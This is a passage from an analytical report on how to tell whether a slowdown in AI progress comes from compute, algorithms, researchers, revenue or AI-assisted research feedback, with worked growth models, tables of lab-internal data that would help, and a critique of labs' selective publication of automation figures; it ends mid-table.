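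These are theoretical capacities. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would be unchanged. But if newer chips fall further short because operators have had less time to tune their software for them, the capacity that customers can use has grown by less than 4.6x.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow, and the arithmetic supports this. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3x as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. If the stock was 1 unit in mid-2025 and 4.6 in mid-2026, the year's sales added 3.6. If sales grow 3.3x again, they will add 11.9 the next year, bringing the stock to 16.5. The stock will then have grown 3.6x instead of 4.6x, even though sales growth did not slow. The next generation of hardware also brings a smaller improvement, about 2.2x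 per chip, compared with 8x from the H200 to the GB300.

Even growth of 4.6x would not keep up with demand growing 10x, or with Google's token volumes. Software would have to make up the difference, through smaller models and more efficient ways of running them.

### How a serving shortage takes compute from research

A laboratory that runs short of serving capacity can raise prices, tighten limits, rent more chips or take chips from research. How many chips it would have to take depends on how quickly its serving becomes more efficient. Suppose a laboratory uses 40% of its compute to serve customers, and over the next year its total compute grows 4x and its customers want 10x as many tokens. If it meets all of that demand, the outcome is as follows.

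| Improvement in tokens per unit of compute | Share of compute used for customers | Growth in compute for research and training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Nothing left |
| 1.5x | 67% | 2.2x |
| 2x | 50% | 3.3x |
| 3x | 33% | 4.4x |

A threefold gain in serving efficiency leaves the laboratory more room for research than before, but with a 1.5x gain, research compute grows at little more than half the rate of total compute. Outsiders can't directly see compute move from research to serving, but changes in usage quotas may indicate it. If a company relaxes its limits without adding chips or serving the model more efficiently, the capacity probably came from its other work.

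Researchers are now also heavy users of their own companies' models. OpenAI reports that, at list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, up 62% in a month, and its 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000 worth, up 105%. At the median rate, a thousand researchers would use about $600 million worth over 250 working days. The actual total would be higher because the heaviest users use so much more. The cost to OpenAI is lower than list prices imply, but the chips running these agents are no longer available for experiments or customers.

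Inference that runs researchers' agents is a research use of compute. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. People answer hypothetical questions loosely, but the result suggests that moving some compute from experiments to agents could speed up research. An analyst who counted all inference as deployment would record that move as a shift away from research, even if the laboratory made it to speed research up.

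### Adoption and finished work

Firms have adopted AI much more slowly than developers have improved it. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, a rate of about 1.35x a year, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). By contrast, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

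A firm counts once in the Census share whether one employee tries a chatbot or a thousand engineers run agents all day, so the share doesn't capture heavier use by existing customers. Anthropic's revenue does, though it also includes sales to individuals and to firms abroad. New American firms alone could hardly have tripled that revenue in three months, so much of the growth probably came from customers who used more. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, likewise reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

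Heavier use of AI doesn't always lead to more finished work. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may have had little value, or other steps, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, may have become the bottleneck.

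A simple calculation shows how strong the second effect could be. If coding originally took about 36% of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast and leaving everything else unchanged would raise the number of releases by 30%. Even a model that reduced coding time to zero would raise it by only 56%. Releases could therefore level off while models kept improving as quickly as ever, so slow adoption or flat output isn't evidence of slow model development.

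Because wide adoption can take years, today's usage figures partly reflect the models of a year or two ago. Existing customers' behaviour is more informative. If people who already pay for AI don't switch to a new model at the same price, the new model probably does little they need that the old one couldn't.

### From slow adoption to lower investment

Slow adoption can still slow development later, because revenue helps pay for compute. Anthropic is an example of rising revenue supporting more compute. Its annualized revenue reportedly approached $45 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI reports that over the same months Anthropic was on course to double its compute spending, from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and that it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity in SpaceXAI's Colossus data centres.

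A hypothetical laboratory spends $40 billion a year on compute, with $30 billion coming from revenue and $10 billion from investors. If revenue triples and investors contribute another $10 billion, the budget grows 2.5x to $100 billion. If revenue grows only 1.5x, the budget grows less than 1.4x, to $55 billion. Investors who had expected revenue to triple might also contribute less.

Revenue can stop growing for reasons other than weak demand. A company without enough chips can't sell more tokens, so its revenue levels off while it raises prices and tightens usage limits. Competition can also keep revenue flat by pushing prices down, even while use grows quickly. If customers buy ten times as many tokens at a tenth of the price, revenue stays the same.

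The order of events helps identify the cause of a slowdown. If weak customer demand is the cause, revenue should weaken first, followed by orders for chips and data centres. Growth in training compute would slow last, perhaps a year or more later, because the laboratory would still be receiving capacity it had already contracted. If the models themselves stopped improving, capability scores would flatten while revenue was still rising, because firms would still be adopting existing models.

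## Models of how a slowdown in one component spreads to the others

Weak revenue can slow the growth of compute, and slower compute growth can in turn slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Both components would then slow, although only one was the cause. Growth accounting can't detect this, because it measures how much each component contributed but not why that contribution changed. An analyst needs a model of how AI research works to identify the cause.

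### From compute to algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of the time horizon on a simple model with two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(AC)

F can be any smooth function. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

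ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. All growth rates here are logarithmic, so they add when the quantities multiply. A rate of 1.5 a year means growth of e^1.5 ≈ 4.5x.

The second equation describes research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

dA/dt is the speed at which algorithms improve, and E is experimental compute. A higher λ means that extra experimental compute speeds up research more. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain takes more compute than the last. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That ratio is constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run:

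growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two results combine into one:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which implies that ε was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

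### The evidence for the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ mainly in size. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark.

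The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the amount of text per parameter fell as the models grew. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant among the models in METR's trend. Adjusting the compute figures for the falling ratio raised R² to 0.949. A curve that bends downwards fits even better, with an R² of 0.972, so ε may be falling.

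This is fairly good evidence for the first equation, though it comes from only two families. How a slowdown spreads depends on the second equation, which the test does not cover. Steady growth in both compute and the time horizon is consistent with compute limiting research, but the laboratories' research staff grew over the same years.

This uncertainty affects the forecast. Month-long tasks are delayed by four years at 50% reliability, from 2029 to 2033, and by seven years at 80%. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. If ε falls as the curve suggests, the delay even for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. Nobody can check these predictions yet because the projected compute slowdown hasn't happened.

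### Accounting shares and causal shares

Suppose that, in natural-log units, compute grows at 1.5 a year and algorithms at 1.2, so effective compute grows at 2.7. In the long-run equation, λ/β must then be 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. These rates are realistic. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic growth at 1.265, or about 3.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.667 to 3.614.

If compute growth halves to 0.75, effective compute growth immediately falls by 0.75. Algorithmic growth then drifts down from 1.2 to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which lowers effective compute growth by another 0.6. The table shows the path if λ is 1 and β is 1.25.

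| Time since compute slowed | Compute growth | Algorithmic growth | Total | Share of the fall that accounting attributes to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.50 | 1.20 | 2.70 | |
| Immediately after | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.95 | 0% |
| 6 months | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.66 | 28% |
| 1 year | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.54 | 36% |
| 2 years | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1.43 | 41% |
| Long run | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.35 | 44% |

If ε is 0.454, as the paper estimates, the time horizon's doubling time would lengthen from about 7 months to about 9 at first, and eventually to almost 14.

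Growth accounting would correctly assign 44% of the fall to algorithms. But there would have been no fall if compute had kept growing at 1.5, so compute's causal share is 100%. A laboratory that mistook the 44% for a causal share might hire more algorithm researchers, who in this model would achieve nothing without more chips.

The gap would be even wider if the laboratory protected its training runs and slowed only its experiments. Training compute would keep growing at 1.5 while algorithmic growth fell to 0.6, so accounting based on training compute would attribute the whole fall to algorithms. The real cause would be visible in the laboratory's total research compute, because most of that compute goes to experiments.

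The model also rules out one of the explanations the statistical decomposition allowed, in which compute almost stops growing but algorithms keep improving as fast as before. With the same values of λ and β, algorithmic growth would drop from 1.2 to 0.48 within a year of compute levelling off, and then approach zero.

Researchers can agree on how much progress came from algorithms and still disagree about what caused the algorithmic progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate from Whitfill and colleagues that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the time horizon. He compares that growth with the growth in research staff, about 2.4x a year, to calculate how much progress a given increase in research labour produces. Whitfill and colleagues, however, attribute the same algorithmic progress to experimental compute.

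### What the order of events can reveal

If a compute shortage causes a slowdown, compute growth should slow first and algorithmic growth later. In the example, algorithmic growth completes half of its fall in about six and a half months. Whitfill and colleagues also expect the adjustment to take on the order of months, but the exact delay depends on β. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, the ratio of λ to β is still 0.8, but half of the fall takes 16 months.

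If researchers run out of ideas, algorithmic progress should slow while compute keeps growing. Compute growth might slow a year or more later, once disappointing models had hurt revenue. A loss of funding could slow hiring and chip purchases at about the same time.

| First change | What should follow | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental and training compute slow | Algorithms slow over the following months | Compute shortage |
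| Only experimental compute slows | Algorithms slow while training runs keep growing | Compute moved away from experiments |
| Algorithms slow while all research compute grows as before | Compute slows a year or more later, if at all | Fewer good ideas, worse data or too few researchers |
| Hiring and compute slow together | Algorithms slow over the following months | Less money for research |

A second test comes when a late data centre opens and compute growth returns to normal. Algorithmic progress should then speed up again within months. If it doesn't, something else was probably slowing it.

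The changes are difficult to date because a halving of capability growth takes roughly seven to nine months to show in an index, about as long as the delay the analyst hopes to measure. The dates should therefore come from separate evidence, such as compute records for one change and repeated training experiments for the other. Training adds another delay. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more, so a discovery may not affect a released model until well after researchers make it.

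The order in which components slow can also mislead about the cause. A laboratory that expects its chips to arrive late may cut experiments in advance to protect an important training run, so algorithmic progress could slow before training compute does. Epoch AI describes scale-dependent algorithms as another compute bottleneck, and their measured gains shrink as soon as training runs grow more slowly.

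### Adding researchers to the model

Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which algorithmic progress depends on labour as well as experimental compute. They replace E with E^(1−α) · L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α is labour's weight. Using estimates for OpenAI, they set α at 0.67, λ/β at 0.95 and staff growth at 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simpler model.

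They conclude that labour makes little difference to the forecast. But it makes a large difference to the diagnosis. If compute growth falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and hiring continues, algorithmic growth falls by only 0.95 × 0.33 × 0.75 ≈ 0.24. Accounting would attribute 24% of the total fall to algorithms, because most of the damage would come directly from smaller training runs rather than from slower research. Without labour in the equation, the same λ/β of 0.95 gives 49%.

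If hiring slowed in proportion to compute, for example because both depend on the same investors, the simpler model's 50% would be right again, but compute would cause only part of the fall.

### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

The version with labour assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is exactly 1. If the price of compute falls 1% relative to wages, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, but when σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits what the other can achieve.

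The usual formula for research output R is:

R = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, this becomes R = 2/(1/E + 1/L). In the table below, compute stays at 10 units while research labour grows, perhaps because AI agents join the human staff.

| Compute | Labour | Research output | Gain from doubling compute | Gain from doubling labour |
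|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 5% | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 100 | 18.2 | 83% | 5% |

The binding constraint on research shifts from labour in the first row to compute in the last, although the amount of compute stays the same. A diagnosis made before a laboratory automates much of its research could therefore be wrong afterwards. The last row is also close to the original model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which only compute matters. When σ is below 1 and labour grows faster than compute, research output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. When σ is above 1, research output eventually grows at the rate of whichever input grows faster.

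Nobody knows σ for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two contradictory estimates, based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and the laboratories bought so much more of it that wages took a smaller share of their budgets. The second estimate measures compute by the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. The cost of one of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet wages still took a smaller share. This gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero,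 and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The choice between the two estimates depends on whether researchers need experiments near the size of frontier models. The data are weak for both. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A different but constant ratio wouldn't matter much, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially fragile because this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and after controlling for training compute, the regression has little left to explain except headcount.

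Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate relies on weaker data than most people realize. A laboratory could learn more by giving some teams extra compute and others extra researchers, then comparing their results.

### The case against a strict compute bottleneck

Tom Davidson argues in a paper for Forethought that compute limits research less than estimates from other industries imply. Those estimates put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. With equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour could speed up research by at most 2 to 100 times, depending on ρ. At ρ = −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, the limit is about 6 times. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible, because researchers with unlimited time could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize every part of the process.

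He also doubts that the economic estimates apply to this case. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The estimates cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms also reorganize production around whatever is plentiful, and fast AI researchers might do that within weeks.

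Davidson's most relevant argument for diagnosing a slowdown is that research needs experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given capability on the same chips. A sceptic could object that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Davidson replies that for a decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of possible near-frontier experiments therefore fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

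This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which only near-frontier experiments matter. It is weaker evidence that compute hardly matters, because the number of researchers rose greatly over the same decade, which may have made up for the missing experiments. If so, progress could still slow when compute growth and hiring slow together.

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 in under a year. Even under this fairly optimistic view, a compute slowdown could spread to algorithmic progress. In the worked example, with ρ at 0 and equal weights, halving compute growth while hiring continued would lower algorithmic growth by 0.3, which is half the reduction in the original model.

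### Feedback from AI-assisted research

AI systems now do some AI research, so better models can help produce better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this the core feedback loop. The loop's strength depends on how much a more capable model adds to research and how much the resulting algorithms add to capability.

The paper's rough calibration measures capability in ECI points, with 6.5 points added each time effective compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). If each point made research about 15% more productive, the feedback would sustain an acceleration without any growth in compute or staff. Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with a model about 16 points above one from early 2025. That comes to about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but the effect should grow.

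Feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration could still hide a compute slowdown. Suppose that in the earlier example AI contributed nothing to research before compute growth halved, and afterwards each ECI point adds 9%. Each unit of growth in effective compute then adds 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59 to the growth of research effort:

growth of A = 0.8 × [0.75 + 0.59 × (0.75 + growth of A)]

Solving this gives algorithmic growth of about 1.8 and total growth of about 2.5, almost as high as the original 2.7, so a chart of capability would show hardly any slowdown. But if compute had kept growing at 1.5, with the same feedback, total growth would have been about 5. The compute shortage has therefore halved the rate of progress, but only a comparison with that scenario shows this.

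The result depends on how strong the feedback is. If each point added only half as much, total growth would be about 1.8, and most of the slowdown would be visible. Feedback also hides a slowdown only while the feedback is getting stronger. Once its strength is constant, halving compute growth halves total growth, as in the model without feedback.

### Where the feedback can fail

The paper lists five inputs that could weaken the loop if they became scarce. The last column describes what each shortage might look like inside a laboratory.

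| Scarce input | Why the feedback weakens | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | AI cannot do every part of the work, such as choosing promising ideas | Finished AI work waits for people to review it |
| Experimental compute | Ideas arrive faster than the laboratory can test them | Longer queues for experiments |
| Inference compute | The laboratory can't run enough AI researchers | Limits on staff use of agents |
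| Data | Better algorithms add less to capability | Gains concentrated where programs can check answers |
| Training compute | The laboratory can't turn better methods into much more capable models | Methods keep improving in small models while the largest models gain less |

Two researchers who co-wrote the paper say in a note for METR that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of the possible bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on compute mixed. Very small experiments can already predict some results at larger scales, but nobody has shown that this works for every important change.

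Feedback can also fade without a shortage of any input, if AI improves only some of the algorithms a model needs. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them four times as efficient every year while the other stays the same. The compute needed falls from 1 to 0.625 in the first year, 0.531 in the second and 0.508 in the third, so overall efficiency improves 1.6x, 1.18x and then 1.05x. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes growth spurts. An analyst could mistake the end of one for a shortage of compute or ideas, even though AI is still improving the first process fourfold every year.

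Tadepalli models another possible bottleneck by separating the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of inference compute. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do new tasks, research is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If it learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Whichever improves more slowly eventually sets the pace. In his simulations, which set σ between research tasks anywhere from 0 to 0.83, efficiency is the slower one 80% of the time. His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold them back first.

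Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the mathematics of intelligence explosions, argues that researchers have neglected how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. If each generation of models takes months to train and deploy, stronger feedback can't make up for a sudden compute shortage within a few weeks.

A slower loop also runs through the economy, as higher output funds further research, which raises output again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop and finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The loop can also spread a slowdown, as a laboratory's dependence on revenue can, because lower output leaves less money for research.

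### Predictions that distinguish the models

The models' predictions differ in two cases: when compute growth slows while the number of researchers keeps growing, and when the number of researchers grows while compute stays the same.

| View of research | Algorithmic growth after compute growth halves | Effect of adding researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve independently of compute | Unchanged | Depends on what drives research |
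| Only experimental compute matters | Falls by half | None |
| Researchers and compute are complements | Falls most where compute is already scarce | Large only while researchers are scarce |
| Researchers and compute are substitutes | Falls little if there are plenty of researchers | Large, even with little compute |
| AI feedback is getting stronger | Falls less than otherwise, or even rises | Depends on which tasks AI still can't do |

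Taking AI tools away from researchers would test the last row. If feedback has been hiding a compute slowdown, algorithmic progress should drop sharply while compute and staff stay the same. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 stopped internal use of its frontier models, but 11 days was probably too short for an effect to show. The pause also stopped reinforcement learning, so even a clear effect would have had two possible causes.

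## Information held by the laboratories and ways to obtain it

Laboratories probably hold most of the data needed to choose between these models. A company has to know how it divides its chips, and its researchers compare new training methods with old ones before adopting them. Outsiders have to estimate or assume the same quantities. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, assumed that AI research used a constant share of all computing power because they had no data on the real share. But they also reported that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, so AI's share had probably grown a great deal.

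### Records that would separate the explanations

| Internal record | Explanations it separates |
|---|---|
| Compute by purpose, month by month | Too little compute in total, or compute moved from research to customers |
| Results at fixed compute, repeated over time | Slower progress in algorithms and data, or smaller training runs |
| Predicted and actual training loss | A problem in the largest run, or a run that was never going to be much better |
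| Number of experiments and share that succeed | Less testing, or fewer good ideas |
| Data purchases, with quantities and prices | Scarce data, or a decision to buy less |
| Staff time by activity | Too few researchers, or researchers busy with reviews and safety work |
| Dates and scores of internal models | Slower development, or slower release |

Experiment records would be especially useful for distinguishing between problems that lower algorithmic progress by the same amount. Suppose a laboratory runs 2,000 experiments a year, adopts 3% of the ideas it tests, and gains 2% in efficiency from each idea it adopts. Its 60 improvements together multiply efficiency by 1.02^60 ≈ 3.3. That factor falls to about 1.8 if the laboratory runs half as many experiments, if half as many succeed, or if each success is worth half as much. More chips might fix a shortage of experiments but would do much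 less for the other two problems.

AI agents can run thousands of tiny experiments, which would lower the share of experiments that succeed even if good ideas were as common as ever. Laboratories should therefore report experiment counts by size and record the compute used per success.

Training loss helps locate a problem within a single model. Researchers can fit a curve to the losses of small runs and use it to predict the loss of a large one. If the loss is higher than predicted, something went wrong at scale, perhaps because the large run repeated too much text. If the loss matches the prediction but the finished model disappoints, post-training is a likelier cause. If the curve predicted only a modest improvement, the limits were the planned compute, data and methods.

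Results at fixed compute measure algorithmic progress most directly, but they can be expensive to obtain. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company might have to train extra models it would never use. Comparing only post-training methods would cost less. The paper also warns that efficiency at a fixed score does not show the best achievable score. For example, the compute needed to reach 50% on a test could fall every year while the record stayed at 75%.

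Records of how staff spend their time could reveal a bottleneck that compute and experiment records would not show. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as its model Claude wrote more of the code. Without time records, an analyst might blame the resulting delay on a shortage of ideas. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify what researchers do on their screens. This would not capture thinking done away from the desk, and staff might reasonably object to it.

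### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed internal measure so far. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of research and development at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at this level or above, and none was at AL5.

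IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal documents and messages of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster research goes. Assuming the index measures shares of working time, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining tasks.

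The index could also show a false stall. Suppose AI's research skill improves at a constant rate and the difficulty of tasks follows a bell curve. If the share above the AL4 threshold rises from 1% to 26% in six months, it should reach about 85% in the next six months and over 99% in the six after that. A chart would show progress speeding up and then almost stopping, even though skill kept improving at the same rate.

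Using Claude to rate Claude's work is another weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method across laboratories. A rater that was always a little generous would distort the trend less than one that Anthropic replaced halfway through. Outside experts could check Claude's ratings by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing its verdicts. A sample of 400 tasks would estimate a 26% share to within about 4 percentage points, enough to confirm a rise from 1%.

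Earlier productivity figures have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a METR survey cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x.

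One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Choosing moments when people had made mistakes makes the models look better than people, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the improvement between models. With so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points.

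### OpenAI's results and Naam's reading of them

OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks can support opposite conclusions. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on four-to-eight-hour ones. These look like large gains. But in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) treated the OpenAI data then available as evidence that the feedback from AI to AI research is weak. He later compared the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time, using data up to October, and found little growth.

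The choice of success rate may explain much of the difference between OpenAI's October figures and Naam's later comparison. A logistic curve fitted through the two March figures (23% and 13%), using the middle of each range, implies that agents complete tasks of about 50 minutes half the time. The same calculation with OpenAI's later figures (46% and 35%) gives 2.2 hours, 2.6 times as long. But the length of task they complete 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are rough because they extend a two-point curve well beyond the data. Success rates for tasks under an hour would test them.

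Naam also estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The economists' calibration implies a shortfall of less than a factor of two, but it relies on the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. If the gain per ECI point were 5 to 10 times below the paper's 15% threshold, the 16-point rise in that calculation would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of this productivity gain, which laboratories could measure better than anyone else.

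Spending records may also show when staff received a new model. Willison (2026) describes a chart of daily AI spending per researcher that stays around $150 from June into July and then climbs to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that OpenAI's employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could confirm when they gained access without revealing anything about how the model works.

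### Selective publication

Laboratories choose which figures to release and when. Chan and colleagues expect them to share strong benchmark results voluntarily and to leave out some weak ones. Even without dishonesty, a laboratory that published the best of five equally noisy measures each quarter would overstate its progress by about 1.2 standard deviations on average.

A growth rate without a starting level can also mislead. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect other research, or from 0.4% to 40%, which would leave much less compute for experiments.

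Readers have also doubted the motives behind such figures. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw some marketing in Anthropic's account of its productivity but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". A sincere company can still be selective about which figures it publishes. Committing in advance to publish the same measures every quarter would do more to reduce this problem.

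### The economists' wish list

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a "wish list" of data that AI companies could feasibly share. The list is meant to help measure whether AI research is accelerating, but most of the items would also help diagnose a slowdown.

| Subject | What outsiders know | What the paper asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Estimates from about 3x to 10x a year | Training compute of models since 2024 |
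| Research staff | Total staff grew 2x to 3x a year | Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate |
| Experimental compute | Its share of research compute at a few companies | Spending by research area over time |
| Inference compute for research | No spending data | Spending by research area over time |
| Total research spending | Estimates without a time series | Yearly totals and a suitable price index |
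| Gains from using AI | Self-reports from 1.4x to 4x | Randomized trials of the benefit from more capable models |
| AI working alone | Benchmark results | Performance on real model-training problems |
| AI's weaknesses in research | Problems with both judgement and execution | Open-ended interviews with staff |
| Return to better algorithms | Estimates that assume equal gains at every scale | Efficiency measured at several scales |
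| Post-training | Few published scaling laws for reinforcement learning | Compute used for post-training |
| Data | Very few spending estimates | Spending by laboratories, or figures from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI |
| Finance | Occasional revenue figures | Revenue over time, and how financing costs respond to better models |

The list also includes requests for newer studies of the trade-off between training and inference compute, more estimates of the value users get from AI, and data linking AI use in particular tasks to economic output. Outsiders could do much of this work.

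The spending figures matter most because they show how fast research effort is growing. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, the paper's formula is:

growth of research effort = sum of (share of spending × growth) for each input

The inputs to algorithmic research are researchers, experimental compute and inference compute for research. The return to research is the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, which combines these inputs. If both grow 3x a year, the return is 1. If both slow to 2x, the return is still 1, and the laboratory is adding effort more slowly. If algorithmic efficiency slows to 2x while effort still grows 3x, the return falls to ln 2/ln 3 ≈ 0.63, which suggests that ideas have become harder to find. The formula is exact only when algorithmic progress is steady, so an analyst would have to wait for it to settle at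 the new rate.

OpenAI's 100-fold figure shows how much the missing spending shares matter. Suppose staff and experimental compute grow 3x a year, and inference compute for research grows 100-fold in six months. If this inference averaged 1% of research spending, total effort would grow about 1.8x over the six months, and at 10%, it would grow about 2.6x. The same algorithmic progress would imply a much lower return to research in the 10% case.

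The paper also recommends the experiment that Ho and Whitfill propose, in which teams get different amounts of compute and staff. Because this would be expensive, the paper suggests two cheaper alternatives. A laboratory could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected doubling compute alone to achieve nearly as much as doubling both, compute would probably be the constraint. Managers may exaggerate the value of whatever they are short of, but answers collected every quarter could still show when the constraint changed.

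METR has already run a small public version of the test of AI working alone, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' early gains were cheap, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. Running the same comparison on a laboratory's own training problems would show whether agents run out of easy improvements there too.

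In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors credit laboratories with releasing a lot of useful data over the previous six months, but say they could release many more facts.

### Routes to the data

No existing disclosure route covers everything on the list.

| Route | What the company provides | Recipient | Frequency | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
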